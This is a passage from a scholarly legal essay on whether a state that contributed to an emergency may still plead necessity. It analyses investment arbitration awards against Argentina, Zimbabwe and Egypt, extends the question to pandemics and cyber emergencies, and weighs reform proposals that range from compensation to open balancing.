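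He found part of that protection in a time limit. In his view, Article XI lets a state suspend its bargain with investors during an emergency, but not replace it with a different economic model. He held Argentina liable because it had kept its controls on gas prices long after the emergency, which he thought ended during 2004. Under a time limit, a government that exploits a crisis can be held liable, whoever caused the crisis. But the limit doesn't protect investors from losses during the emergency itself, and it gives a government little reason to avoid bad policies beforehand.

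Remiro Brotóns then argued that Argentina would have met the condition had it applied. He stressed the shocks from abroad and relied on the economist Nouriel Roubini, who disagreed with Edwards and thought that no other emerging country had faced such large shocks in such quick succession. He also pointed out that the IMF's managing director had presented Argentina as an example to others.

He concluded that Argentina's contribution was not "substantial so as to prevail over external shocks". This threshold is much higher than the ILC's. If domestic policy accounted for 40 per cent of the crisis, Argentina's plea would fail under the ILC's wording but not under his.

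Some of his reasoning on the facts is open to doubt. He wrote that a crisis would have come "with or without fiscal problems", but a state can contribute substantially to an emergency that would have happened anyway, as in the case of the neglected dykes. He attributed most of the deficit to rising debt payments, although Argentine governments had chosen to borrow the money. On the "only way" condition, he argued that nobody can prove that different measures would have worked better, but it is no easier to prove his own claim that a crisis would have come even with different budgets.

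### Impregilo, EDF and Urbaser

Several European investors sued under treaties with no equivalent of Article XI. Their tribunals had to apply the customary rule directly and differed widely on what it required.

Impregilo, an Italian construction group, had a stake in a water company that served the suburbs of Buenos Aires. In June 2011, the tribunal hearing its claim against Argentina read the bar broadly, holding that even a lesser degree of fault could be enough to bar the plea and that the state need not have intended the result. On this view, a government can lose the plea because of well-meant policies that were badly designed.

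So low a threshold is hard to distinguish from requiring no fault at all. After a collapse, almost any policy that contributed to it will look badly designed. Unless the tribunal asks what a careful government would have known at the time, a test of lesser fault gives much the same results as the substantial-contribution test, but it also implies that the state did something wrong.

EDF, a French electricity company, had invested in power distribution in the province of Mendoza. In 2012, the tribunal hearing its claim required Argentina to prove that it had not contributed to the crisis, and Argentina failed to do so. Placing the burden of proof on the state is the orthodox position, and the opposite position had helped Argentina in LG&E.

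Urbaser, a Spanish company, was a shareholder in the same water company as Impregilo. In December 2016 its tribunal asked whether Argentina had aimed its policies at causing a crisis, or "must have known" that one would follow. It found neither, so the bar did not apply. Impregilo's tribunal had reached the opposite conclusion about Argentina's part in the same crisis.

The Urbaser test protects a state from being judged with hindsight, but it may be too lenient. Few governments know that their policies will end in collapse, and those that suspect it have an incentive not to write it down. The grain exporter that sold its reserves without checking any forecasts could probably still plead necessity, because it did not know that a shortage was coming. Most people would call the sale careless, and the treaty partner waiting for its grain would have good reason to object.

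In 1980, Roberto Ago worried about a state whose lax financial policy was partly to blame for the danger it faced. Under the Impregilo approach, that state cannot plead necessity. Under Urbaser, it still can, unless it must have known where its lax policy would lead. A negligence test would fall between the two by letting a tribunal ask how lax the policy was by the standards of the time, but none of the tribunals clearly adopted one. The Continental Casualty tribunal came closest when it considered the praise Argentina's policies had received from abroad.

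### Law, evidence or burden of proof?

The table sets out how eleven tribunals dealt with Argentina's contribution.

| Case | Year | Test applied | Conduct examined | Did contribution count against Argentina? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 2005 | Substantial contribution | Policies from the 1980s to "2002 and thereafter" | Yes |
| LG&E | 2006 | Fault mentioned; investors had to prove contribution | Mainly the response to the crisis | No |
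| Enron | 2007 | Substantial contribution, justified by fault | About a decade of policy | Yes, but annulled in 2010 |
| Sempra | 2007 | Substantial contribution, justified by fault | About a decade of policy | Yes, but annulled in 2010 on another ground |
| Continental Casualty | 2008 | Close to a fault test, under the treaty clause | Policies up to the collapse | No |
| National Grid | 2008 | Substantial contribution through factors the state controlled | Policies before the crisis and conduct during it | Yes |
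| Impregilo | 2011 | Lesser fault or an unintended result is enough | Policies before the crisis | Yes |
| El Paso | 2011 | Substantial contribution, read into the treaty clause | Failure to control deficit, debt and labour market | Yes, by a majority |
| EDF | 2012 | Argentina had to disprove contribution | Policies before the crisis | Yes |
| Apparently Mobil Exploration | 2013 | As in El Paso | As in El Paso | Yes, with one arbitrator disagreeing |
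| Urbaser | 2016 | Intention, or the state "must have known" | Policies before the crisis | No |

Differences in the evidence explain little of this disagreement. Each tribunal had its own record, but all of them examined the same crisis, and the same experts testified repeatedly. The economists Edwards and Roubini gave conflicting opinions in Enron, and the arbitrators in Remiro Brotóns's case had to weigh the views of the same two experts. Those arbitrators disagreed about whether Argentina's contribution to the crisis was substantial, even though they had identical evidence.

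The legal test each tribunal applied explains much more about the rulings. Every tribunal that asked only how much Argentina's policies had contributed ruled against it. The three that found no bar either considered what the government knew and how responsibly it behaved, or required the investors to prove their case, and the LG&E tribunal did both. Some arbitrators may have first decided whether Argentina deserved to win and then chosen a test to match. The results alone can't rule this out, because there were so few cases and several arbitrators sat in more than one.

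Arbitrators who apply the same test can still reach different results. Remiro Brotóns applied the substantial-contribution test, as his colleagues did, but would have cleared Argentina. He disagreed with them about how large a contribution must be to count as "substantial" and how much weight to give the foreign shocks. The first is a legal question that the ILC left open. The second is a disagreement about economics that a clearer article would not have resolved.

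The burden of proof matters most when a tribunal cannot decide between the experts, which must have happened more often than the awards suggest. It clearly helped produce the opposite results in LG&E and EDF. Remiro Brotóns accepted that a state pleading customary necessity would have to show that it had not substantially contributed to the emergency. But he then adopted the LG&E tribunal's finding that there was "no serious evidence" of a contribution, even though a lack of evidence should count against the state if it carries the burden.

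The dispute over the burden of proof is partly about which test applies. Under the any-cause reading, Argentina would have had to disprove every link between ten years of government conduct and the collapse, so placing the burden on it would have decided the case against it. Under a negligence test, Argentina could have tried to meet that burden with its own forecasts, the IMF's advice and evidence of what warnings it had or had not received. The investors could then have pointed to its missed deficit targets.

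## Land seizures, pandemics and cyberattacks, 2015 to 2026

In the Argentine cases, arbitrators had to trace a financial collapse back through ten years of budgets and exchange-rate policy. The tribunal in von Pezold v. Zimbabwe (2015) had an easier task. Zimbabwe claimed that the occupation of white-owned farms had left it no choice but to take the land, but the investors had detailed evidence that the government had helped the occupiers.

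### Zimbabwe's farm occupations

In early 2000 Zimbabwean voters rejected a proposed constitutional change by 55 per cent to 45. Global Arbitration News' *Zimbabwe Part I* (2016) reports that veterans of the independence war then began to occupy white-owned farms, and that the government responded with the Fast Track Land Reform Programme. The programme limited compensation to the value of improvements to the land and left the former colonial power to pay it. In 2005 the government amended the constitution to transfer large areas to the state without compensation or legal redress.

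The von Pezold family invested in Zimbabwe in 1988, after independence, and later lost title to 37 properties on three estates. They brought claims under Zimbabwe's investment treaties with Germany and Switzerland. Zimbabwe pleaded necessity for the period from 16 February 2000 to 16 March 2013. It said the police could not control the occupiers, and that the only alternative to giving them land was bloodshed.

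The ICSID tribunal found that the government had been "directly assisting and supporting" the occupiers (para. 662) and had instructed the police not to act (para. 645). The investors presented evidence of transport, money and letters in which officials told settlers which plots to occupy. The tribunal concluded that Zimbabwe had contributed to its economic decline and was "one of the primary instigators of the situation" (para. 667). Zimbabwe therefore failed the condition in Article 25(2)(b).

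The investors had argued, citing the Impregilo award against Argentina, that a state's contribution to the emergency must be substantial but need not be intended. The tribunal did not say whether it agreed. It found that the government had deliberately encouraged the occupations, and thought the government "could not have been completely unaware" that moving land from experienced farmers to unskilled settlers would harm agricultural exports (para. 666). Those findings would defeat Zimbabwe's plea under the substantial-contribution test and almost any fault test, so the tribunal had little need to choose between them.

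The plea had already failed on several other conditions, so the finding did not decide the case. The tribunal held that the occupations had threatened the ruling party rather than the state, and that the police could have brought them under control (paras 636-637). Zimbabwe also had other options (para. 646). Its High Court had ordered the police to act, and Britain had offered £36 million if the occupations and violence ended first. Finally, the land programme discriminated by race, which breached an obligation owed to the international community as a whole (paras 657-659).

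It is less clear which emergency Zimbabwe had contributed to. It contributed to the occupations by helping the occupiers, but paragraph 667 is mainly about the economy. In paragraph 636 the tribunal had said that any peril to the state arose only after the land programme, which the investors were complaining about. The reasoning risks the same circularity as the phrase "2002 and thereafter" in the CMS award.

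The order of events makes the problem less serious in Zimbabwe's case. When officials began seizing farms in 2000, the economic peril did not yet exist, so a tribunal can reject a plea of necessity for that date without using the contribution bar. By 2005, when the von Pezolds lost their titles, the economy was in steep decline. The seizures of other people's farms since 2000 had helped cause that decline and were separate from the taking of the von Pezolds' titles, so the tribunal could fairly count them as Zimbabwe's contribution.

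Zimbabwe also blamed others for the emergency. It said foreign governments had not paid for land reform as promised, that it had inherited a debt of more than $700 million from the Rhodesian government, and that the dispossessed farmers had failed to train the settlers who replaced them. The tribunal called the last argument "irrational" and held that other states had no duty to keep helping a government that was discriminating by race and seizing foreign currency (paras 665-666).

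The loss of foreign money surely made the decline worse. But it was a lawful and fairly predictable reaction to what the government had done, so it did little to help Zimbabwe argue that its own contribution was small. Argentina could make that argument more strongly because it had not caused Russia's 1998 default.

The tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to return the farms. Investment tribunals rarely order restitution, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development noted in *ICSID tribunal orders Zimbabwe to return expropriated farms*.

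### Egypt's gas shortage

The tribunal in Unión Fenosa v. Egypt faced a much harder question in 2018. Unión Fenosa Gas, a Spanish company, exported liquefied Egyptian gas from a plant at Damietta. Egypt almost stopped supplying the plant, which in 2012-2013 received 0.3 billion cubic metres of the 58.8 billion the country produced. Egypt blamed the revolution of 2011 and said it had to send the gas to power stations because blackouts would have led to more violence. Unión Fenosa replied that Egypt had caused its own shortage by encouraging demand and discouraging supply.

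The tribunal largely agreed with the company about the history. It noted in its award (published by italaw) that disruptions at Damietta had begun in 2006, five years before the revolution. Egypt had promoted and subsidised the use of gas since the late 1990s. It also capped the price it paid producers and kept the cap when their costs rose sharply from 2004. Producers therefore had little reason to look for new fields, which witnesses said took six to twelve years to bring into production. The imbalance between supply and demand was well known by 2006, and output peaked in 2009. The tribunal held that the "proximate cause" of the cuts at Damietta lay in these long-standing policies (para. 8.45).

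The tribunal nevertheless did not find that Egypt had contributed to the situation. It said that contribution "does not fit easily with long term macro-economics" (para. 8.59), because one can always trace a state of necessity back to mistakes a state made years or decades earlier, often without knowing they were mistakes. The tribunal called for a "common-sense interpretation" under which the contributing event must be close in time to the emergency (para. 8.60). It was "not inclined" to apply the bar to Egypt, which had intended neither the unrest nor the shortage, but it expressly left the point undecided because the plea had failed on other grounds (para. 8.61).

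This contrasts sharply with National Grid, where Argentina's earlier policies counted against it because they had made the country vulnerable. It is also the clearest statement in these awards that a tribunal should limit how far back it looks. But the limit does not obviously help Egypt, because the government kept the subsidies until 2014 and so was still adding to the imbalance when the blackouts came.

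The tribunal's remark about intention is also hard to reconcile with its account of the facts. Egypt did not want a gas shortage, but it knew for years that one was developing and took little or no action, which most people would call negligent. Egypt would probably have lost the plea under a negligence test, and more easily still under the substantial-contribution test, which the tribunal quoted with approval. The tribunal seems to have had something like the Urbaser test in mind, but without the part about what the state must have known.

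This leniency did not help Egypt, because the tribunal also relied on the long-standing policies to explain why the cuts were not the "only way" to protect an essential interest. A separate and better reason for that finding was that Egypt could have shared the shortage more evenly, whoever had caused it. In 2012-2013 it reduced supplies to industrial users by 12 per cent and to power stations by 14 per cent, but cut Unión Fenosa's contractual volumes by 96 per cent (para. 8.46).

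The arbitrators unanimously found that Egypt had not proved necessity, according to the case summary *Unión Fenosa Gas, S.A. v. Arab Republic of Egypt*. The company won more than $2 billion. In *The 2011 Egyptian Revolution and the Defence of Necessity*, Lee fairly reads the award as continuing a strict approach to the "only way" condition. The award is more lenient on whether Egypt contributed to the emergency, but the tribunal's views on that question did not affect the outcome.

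Outside the Argentine cases, tribunals have had few chances to develop the law. *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* lists only four states that had pleaded necessity in published investment awards: Argentina, Bolivia, Egypt and Zimbabwe. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, cites a fifth, Madagascar, in a case about police inaction. In April 2020, the tribunal in that case said that merely stating the idea that inaction was the "only way" showed it had no basis (para. 347). When a plea fails that easily, arbitrators need not decide whether the state contributed to the emergency.

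### Preparing for a pandemic

Governments closed borders and businesses in 2020 to contain COVID-19. Islam and Sarker expected many foreign investors to sue over such measures and many states to plead necessity. In *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (2021), Diamond argued that the contribution bar would make the plea "virtually impossible" to sustain.

His argument starts from duties that states already owe. The International Health Regulations, a treaty concluded under the World Health Organization (WHO), require states to maintain disease surveillance, report dangerous outbreaks and keep the capacity to respond to them. According to the WHO, states generally do not comply. Diamond thinks a tribunal could treat such a breach as prima facie evidence that the state contributed to the emergency, which would be enough unless the state rebutted it. This is especially so where the duty exists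 to prevent the very emergency the state is pleading, because the state would then obviously be profiting from its own wrong.

States are likely to commit more breaches once the disease is spreading. The regulations require travel restrictions to have a scientific basis, and most states that imposed them in 2020 failed to notify the WHO as they should have. Diamond also points to human rights treaties, which protect life, health, free movement and equal treatment. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency, but only through necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory measures that they report to the United Nations.

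He also points out that preparing for a pandemic takes years, because governments have to pass emergency laws, write response plans and stock masks and medicines. He sees nothing in Article 25(2)(b) to stop a tribunal from counting a failure at any stage against the state, however long ago it happened. If a state had taken no steps, the tribunal could conclude that it had wilfully ignored a known risk.

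Diamond wrote that no tribunal had considered whether the bar has a time limit, but the Unión Fenosa tribunal had done so three years earlier, in paragraph 8.60. The limit it suggested would help only a state whose failures were all in the distant past, so it would do little for one whose health ministry had no masks in 2010 and still had none in 2019.

The bigger weakness is the inference from breach to contribution, because breaking a health duty does not by itself make an emergency worse. A government that closed its airports without telling the WHO broke the regulations, but its failure to notify did not spread the virus. An overly broad travel ban may violate the right to free movement and still slow the disease. If the ban is also the measure that the investor is suing over, a tribunal cannot fairly count it as a contribution. Most of the pandemic-response breaches Diamond lists would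 therefore count for little under the substantial-contribution test.

Failures of preparation are more serious, but their effect on the plea depends on which act the state is trying to excuse. Suppose a government lets its national stock of masks expire to save money. When a pandemic arrives, it seizes masks that a foreign-owned factory had contracted to sell abroad, and it closes a foreign-owned hotel to slow infection. The government plainly contributed to the shortage of masks, perhaps more than anything else. It contributed much less to the need to close hotels, since countries with ample masks closed them too. A tribunal applying the substantial-contribution test could reject the plea for the masks and accept it for the hotel, provided the government met the other conditions.

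To do that, the tribunal has to define the "situation of necessity" narrowly enough. Almost no state contributed to the pandemic itself, except perhaps one that concealed an early outbreak, but almost every state contributed to the overall condition of its health system, so Diamond is right if the situation is defined that way. The better definition is the particular danger that made the government break its obligation, because the state is pleading necessity to explain that breach.

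Even then the state would struggle, because it normally carries the burden of proof. It would need to estimate how the outbreak would have gone with better surveillance or more hospital beds, and epidemiologists could reasonably disagree widely. The state would have no realistic chance under the any-cause reading, but it might succeed under the substantial-contribution test if its failures had little to do with the measure it took. Diamond has shown that the bar is dangerous for a state in a pandemic, but "virtually impossible" overstates the difficulty.

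### Neglected networks and cyber operations abroad

Lahmann imagines malware in the control system of a Norwegian gas pipeline. The pressure is rising and the pipe may burst within hours, at the start of winter. Specialists trace the attack to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns it. They could stop the attack by destroying the server, but this would probably violate Russia's sovereignty.

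Norway could not easily justify this as a countermeasure, because it would first have to show that Russia was responsible for a wrongful act, which a plea of necessity does not require. Norway made this point in a statement that the United Nations published in 2021, and added that a state may under certain conditions disrupt an attack even if this violates a third country's sovereignty. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland have also accepted since 2019 that necessity can apply to cyber emergencies. Sweden agreed in 2022 but said the plea would "only rarely" be available.

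Lahmann finds the states' published positions vague about how necessity would work in practice. He urges governments to consider more explicitly what happens when a state has neglected its own networks, for example by failing to install a routine security update that would have kept the attackers out.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, says in its commentary on Rule 26 that a state's "mere failure to take preventive measures" does not bar a plea of necessity (para. 19). Lahmann could not tell how the experts had reached that conclusion, and it is hard to reconcile with the ILC's wish in 1980 to cover failures of prevention. Perhaps the experts thought that a deliberate attack matters more than the weakness it exploits, much as people blame the burglar rather than the householder who left a window open. But the householder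 still contributed to the burglary in the ordinary sense of "contributed".

Lahmann thinks serious neglect should count against a state that pleads necessity. He points out that in 2004 the UN General Assembly listed basic measures for protecting critical networks, including warning systems and contingency plans. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a norm that states should take appropriate measures to protect their critical infrastructure. The norm is voluntary, so breaking it is not unlawful, but he argues that a tribunal may consider it when deciding whether a state contributed substantially to the emergency. His argument is a milder version of Diamond's use of the health regulations, and it avoids the mistake of treating every lapse as proof of contribution.

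He sets the threshold at "complete negligence" and requires a causal link between the neglect and the peril. No state can make its networks perfectly safe, and without a fault requirement, poor states would lose the plea more often than rich ones because they can afford less protection.

The case for requiring fault is stronger for cyberattacks than for financial crises. A single bad budget was one of hundreds of causes of Argentina's crisis, but one missed update can be the attackers' only way in, so a trivial lapse may contribute decisively. The substantial-contribution test would then bar the plea even if the country's security was otherwise excellent. But a capable attacker might well have found another route if that one had been closed, so the state could argue that the missed update made little difference.

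A "complete negligence" standard still seems too lenient. A country with a good national security agency might still ignore a specific warning about its main gas pipeline for two years. It would not be completely negligent, but it would have left the pipeline open to an attack it had been warned about. An ordinary negligence test, adjusted for what the state could afford, would bar the plea in that case but allow it after a missed update that a reasonably careful operator might also have overlooked.

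The interests of the other state also matter. The server's owner may not know that attackers are using it, and the state where it is located may have done nothing wrong. If a careless state can destroy the server without incurring responsibility, the owner and the other state bear part of the harm from its carelessness. Compensation under Article 27 could reduce this unfairness if the careless state had to pay it.

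Lahmann argues that a tribunal applying the "only way" condition should consider only the alternatives that remain when the peril becomes imminent, when it is too late to install a missed software update. A state's earlier carelessness therefore matters only to whether it contributed to the emergency. In Unión Fenosa, by contrast, the tribunal considered Egypt's old policies mainly under the "only way" condition. Lahmann's approach makes the meaning of "contributed" much more important, because contribution may be the only ground for rejecting a plea from a careless state that had no options left.

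Preparation can still help a state meet the "only way" condition. Lahmann suggests that governments adopt emergency plans that start with measures on their own networks, such as disconnecting affected systems, and move to operations abroad only if those fail. A state that followed such a plan should receive the benefit of the doubt, even if experts later find a gentler measure that would have worked. The plan would also help show that the state had not been careless about its security.

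A state that loses the plea may also create difficulties for its allies. In Lahmann's example, Norway lacks the code to break into the server and asks the United States for it. Under Article 16 of the ILC's Articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is itself responsible. If Norway's neglect defeats its plea, the attack on the server is wrongful, and the United States may be responsible for assisting if it knew the circumstances. Lahmann notes that allies might therefore prefer to share as little information as possible, although a state that deliberately avoids learning of illegality despite credible evidence cannot escape responsibility that way. He also does not think the United States could solve the problem by attacking the server itself and pleading Norway's emergency, because in his view only a state that is itself in an emergency should be able to plead necessity.

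## Whether the bar should be kept, narrowed or replaced

If Diamond is even partly right that states could hardly ever plead necessity in a pandemic, the contribution bar needs a good justification. Some writers would limit the bar to states that create an emergency on purpose. Others would let a state that contributed to an emergency plead necessity, but make it pay for the harm.

### The case for a bar

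A state that can shift the losses from a crisis onto its treaty partners has less reason to prevent one. Sykes, in *Economic “Necessity” in International Law* (2015), explains this moral hazard through two American cases about boats in storms. In one, a dock owner's servant cast off a boat that had tied up without permission, and the dock owner had to pay damages. In the other, a boat stayed tied up and battered the dock, and the boat's owner had to pay for the damage. Sykes notes that courts in such cases rarely consider whether the boat should have been out in that weather. If boat owners could shelter at other people's docks without paying for any damage, they would take too many risks with the weather.

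Sykes sees the same danger in Argentina. Investors had asked for prices in dollars because the country had a long history of heavy borrowing and inflation, and they feared it would happen again. He thinks it "borders on deceit" for a government to promise protection against bad economic policy and then cancel that protection because bad policy has wrecked the economy.

It also seems unfair to leave the loss with the neighbour that was relying on the exporter's grain, because it had no say in the decision to sell the reserves. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, makes a similar point about sovereign equality. A state that pleads necessity has chosen to put its own interest above another state's legal right, and he sees no obvious reason why the other state should bear the resulting loss. But he uses this argument to support compensation, and it does not show that the first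 state acted wrongfully in the emergency.

The third concern is abuse. Desierto (2016), in *The Modern International Law of Necessity With and Beyond Economics*, notes that states have repeatedly invoked necessity to excuse breaches of treaties, and that the ILC made the conditions strict for that reason. She warns that an unrestrained plea could encourage governments to act irresponsibly on their own authority. The risk of abuse is a strong reason not to let each state judge its own emergency, but a weaker reason for the contribution bar, because a state that invents or exaggerates a peril already fails the other conditions. The bar is needed mainly against a government that deliberately creates a real emergency, and hardly anyone thinks such a government should be allowed to plead necessity.

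### A numerical example

Different rules give a government different incentives. Suppose a state can spend 5 on a precaution, such as storing grain, that cuts the chance of a crisis from 20 to 10 per cent. In a crisis, the state would lose 100 if it kept its treaty obligation. Breaking the obligation would reduce its own loss to 30 but impose a loss of 60 on its treaty partners.

Once a crisis has begun, breach is the less harmful choice, because the total loss is 90 rather than 100. The precaution is also worth taking, because it reduces the expected loss to everyone from 18 (20 per cent of 90) to 14 (the 5 spent on the precaution plus 10 per cent of 90).

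The table shows what the state itself can expect to pay under four rules. Under the fault test used here, the state is denied the plea, and so must pay the 60, only if it skipped the precaution.

| Rule | State's cost without the precaution | State's cost with the precaution | Total cost after the state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plea, no compensation | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| State always pays the 60 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
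| Fault test | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| Bar that makes the state perform | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Under a free plea, the state saves 2 by skipping the precaution but raises everyone's combined loss by 4. The other three rules all make the precaution worthwhile. But a bar that makes the state perform wastes 10 in every crisis, because the state loses 100 by performing, while not performing would mean a loss of 30 for the state and 60 for its partners.

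Whether the actual bar causes this waste depends on what happens after a state loses its plea. If the state can break the obligation and pay damages, its costs are the same as in the second row, and nothing is wasted. The waste arises if a court orders the state to perform, or if the government performs out of respect for the law. The second possibility makes the bar hard to recommend, because it would work well only when governments ignored it.

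Making the state pay also gives it a reason to perform when breach would cause the greater total loss. If the breach cost others 80 instead of 60, the total loss from breach would be 110, and performance would be better overall. A state that had to pay the 80 would perform. Unless another condition of Article 25 stopped it, a state that could plead necessity without paying would still break the obligation, as would a careful state under the fault test.

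The fault test is also harder for a tribunal to apply, because arbitrators would have to work out after the crisis what the precaution would have cost and how much it would have reduced the risk. Sykes points out that this information may be expensive or impossible to obtain, and he counts that in favour of making the state pay regardless of fault.

However, governments may not weigh future losses as the example assumes. Suppose the ministers expect to be out of office when the crisis comes and count only half of its cost. If the state always has to pay, they put the cost of skipping the precaution at 9 and the cost of taking it at 9.5, so they skip it. Under the fault test, skipping it still costs 9 by their count, but taking it costs only 6.5, because the precaution protects the state's plea as well as reducing the risk. They therefore take it. The drawback is that when a careful state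 suffers a crisis anyway, its treaty partners bear the loss of 60.

### The case against it

In *On the Necessity of Necessity Measures*, a reply to Sykes, van Aaken (2015) argues that the contribution condition makes little sense in economic crises, except where a government has behaved egregiously. Even a country hit by a fall in the world price of its main export could have diversified its economy or hedged against it. She says that, with hindsight, a tribunal will always find that the state contributed, so the condition does not separate good pleas from bad ones.

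This is true of the any-cause reading, but "always" is too strong. Three tribunals, one of them a year after she wrote, found that the bar did not apply to Argentina. They did so by considering fault or placing the burden of proof on the investors, which supports her view that causation alone is a poor test.

Brigitte Stern, an arbitrator in both Impregilo and El Paso, disagreed with her colleagues' findings on contribution. Manton reports that she asked in El Paso whether the United States should answer for the worldwide subprime crisis because its securities regulator had not watched the banks closely enough. The comparison is effective because lax supervision is an ordinary failing. But a reasonable reply is that the regulator did contribute substantially, and that foreign states should not have to absorb the cost.

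In 1980, the West German delegate in the UN General Assembly's legal committee raised a harder case for defenders of the bar. He imagined a tanker that runs aground because the coastal state has failed to mark a newly discovered reef. The ship is leaking huge quantities of oil, and the state wants to bomb it, as Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*. He thought it unfair to forbid the bombing unless the state had caused the danger deliberately or fraudulently.

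Bombing the wreck is clearly the best thing the state can do by that point. It may also protect other countries' beaches, and the shipowner loses only a ruined ship. The state's earlier negligence is a good reason to make it pay for the ship, but not to call the bombing wrongful.

Sykes makes the same objection with his boat example. Even if the boat's owner was careless to go out, few people would let the dock owner send the passengers to drown in order to discourage careless sailing. He adds that strictness is justified only if it reliably deters bad policy, and he doubts that it does. The officials who cause a crisis rarely bear its costs, most of which fall on ordinary citizens. Argentine voters and crowds had already forced out a series of failed governments, and he finds it fanciful to expect strict investment law to deter bad policy when that had not.

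### Limiting the bar to deliberate emergencies

Manton would bar the plea only if the state intended to bring about the emergency or knew that its conduct was virtually certain to do so. Merely intending the act that led to the emergency would not be enough. This is close to the narrowest of the readings that the Enron annulment committee listed. The grain exporter could still plead necessity even if it had sold its reserves recklessly.

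He argues first that the wider bar has little basis in what states and tribunals did before the Argentine cases. Among the classical writers, Pufendorf required the party in need to be free of fault, but Grotius and Vattel did not. In a 1905 arbitration between France and Venezuela, the umpire in substance accepted a plea of necessity even though Venezuela had caused the problem by a "grave error", granting a French company a concession on disputed territory. When governments discussed the ILC's draft in 1980, Brazil, Finland and Italy supported the contribution clause, while West Germany, Israel, Tunisia and Argentina were among those with doubts.

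This evidence weakens the claim that the any-cause reading reflects customary law. It does not establish Manton's own test, since doubts about a broad bar could equally support a negligence test. The 1905 case is also less favourable to the state than it first appears, because Venezuela cancelled the concession but accepted a duty to compensate.

Manton's second argument is that a broad bar defeats the purpose of necessity, which he describes as a safety valve against applying the law however harsh the results. He also doubts that a state usually profits from its own emergency, since it is normally the main victim. Argentina was the main victim of its crisis, but a state can suffer badly in a crisis and still gain by passing part of the loss to someone else. The state in the numerical example loses 30 in every crisis under a free plea and still has no reason to take the precaution.

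Manton's test therefore depends heavily on compensation, which he believes a state must pay for material loss even when its plea succeeds. He relies on older writers and arbitrations, and on Hungary's acceptance of such a duty in the Danube case. But the law is less settled than he suggests. The ILC's commentary calls compensation a "proper condition" for relying on some defences, but, as *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* points out, it does not say which ones. Where no compensation is due, Manton's test comes close to letting any merely reckless state plead necessity without consequence.

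Manton would also allow tribunals to reduce the compensation a state owes, to spare a struggling population. Ian Brownlie took a similar view in his separate opinion in a 2003 case against the Czech Republic, observing that even states responsible for wars of aggression do not have to face economic ruin. His colleagues nevertheless awarded the investor more than $350 million, about as much as the country spent on health in a year. Such reductions are easy to defend, but they also weaken the deterrent on which Manton relies.

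Finally, intention is hard to prove, even in Manton's own example. He cites Zimbabwe as a state that deliberately brought about its emergency, and the tribunal did call it "one of the primary instigators" of the situation behind the peril. But the tribunal was more cautious about what the government foresaw. It said the government could not have been "completely unaware" of the harm to agricultural exports, which does not establish that it knew an economic collapse was virtually certain.

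### Deference and deferred compensation

Sykes would replace the strict bar with a duty to pay compensation. He argues that tribunals can verify that a country is running out of money or foreign currency, but are badly placed to decide whether breaking a treaty was the only solution. They should therefore largely defer to the state's claim of necessity and order compensation, payable once the state has recovered. Interest could be set below the rate at which the state could have borrowed during the crisis, so the compensation would be partial.

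He also describes a milder option, in which tribunals could review short emergency measures leniently and become stricter the longer a measure lasts. The idea comes from world trade law, where a state that temporarily protects an industry from imports must later remove the protection and wait before using it again. Such review would discourage a government from prolonging an emergency, but it would do little about the carelessness that caused it.

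In the numerical example, partial compensation still gives the state a reason to take the precaution if it expects to pay more than 20 of the 60. At exactly 20, its expected cost is 10 with or without the precaution, and below 20 it does better to take the risk. A tribunal could therefore give a poor country considerable relief without removing the incentive, though in a real case nobody would know where the threshold lay.

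The main weakness of Sykes's alternative, compensation, is that his reason for doubting the bar applies to it too. If politicians ignore the damage a crisis does to their own citizens, they may well ignore a compensation bill that arrives ten years later. Sykes acknowledges that economists have no accepted model of what officials try to achieve. He thinks officials still have some reason to avoid waste, because money spent on compensation cannot go to their supporters. That may be so, but by the same reasoning the bar would also deter them to some extent. His stronger argument is that compensation does not condemn a state for taking the least harmful course.

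He also overstates how strict the present law is when he writes that "any evidence of imprudent behavior" defeats the plea. The ILC's commentary requires a substantial contribution, and Article 25 does not mention imprudence.

Van Aaken broadly accepts deferred and reduced compensation but thinks Sykes pays too little attention to investors, who can also be careless, and more so when they expect compensation. The gas company in the CMS case had borrowed in dollars although credit in pesos was available, and had apparently not hedged against a devaluation. She thinks no diligent investor would have assumed that the fixed exchange rate would last the 35 years of the licence. Investors had also earned high returns in the 1990s, which she regards as payment for accepting this kind of risk. She would reduce compensation if the investor could have avoided the loss, for instance by taking out insurance.

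She also has practical doubts about deferral. Accountants would probably write down a claim against an unstable country immediately, so a promise of later payment may be worth little to the investor. The debt would also raise the state's borrowing costs and could slow its recovery. The write-down does not undermine deterrence, which depends on what the state expects to pay. The effect on recovery is more serious, because compensation that prolongs a crisis would harm the people the plea is meant to protect.

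Desierto questions whether tribunals could adopt Sykes's approach under existing treaties. She accepts that comparisons with contracts are useful, but argues that a treaty is an exercise of sovereign power and that arbitrators have to start from its text. In her view, many current treaties lack the flexible language his reading requires. His ideas are more useful to governments writing new treaties, because they can make their emergency clauses as broad as they like.

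Sykes argues that Article XI of the United States–Argentina treaty permits emergency measures but does not mention compensation, so a tribunal could still order it. Her objection to this reading is strong, because the reading conflicts with the CMS annulment committee's view that nothing is owed while the clause applies. Her objection is weaker for customary necessity, because Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed. In defending strict conditions, she also does not explain why a state that meets all the other conditions should lose its plea over an innocent mistake.

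### Weighing the interests and avoiding hindsight

Sloane would change the plea more fundamentally. He finds the meaning of "contributed" in Article 25 unclear, and he would have tribunals openly weigh the interests, policies and values at stake in each dispute. In his view, they should ask what best promotes human dignity and welfare, and give up the older idea that a state has a natural right to preserve itself. Tribunals could then treat a state's contribution to the emergency as one consideration among several, and a careless government could still defend its export ban by showing that the ban had prevented starvation.

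But Sloane himself stresses how much necessity depends on reliable institutions. National legislatures and courts keep the defence under control, and he doubts that international law has anything comparable. Open weighing would give more discretion to arbitrators who already reached opposite results under a fixed text. Manton is more optimistic. He points out that lawyers already make difficult comparisons when they judge whether self-defence was proportionate, and he thinks one side's interest is usually far more urgent than the other's. That may often be true of a country in crisis and a foreign shareholder, but a tribunal would still have to decide how much the country's earlier mistake should count.

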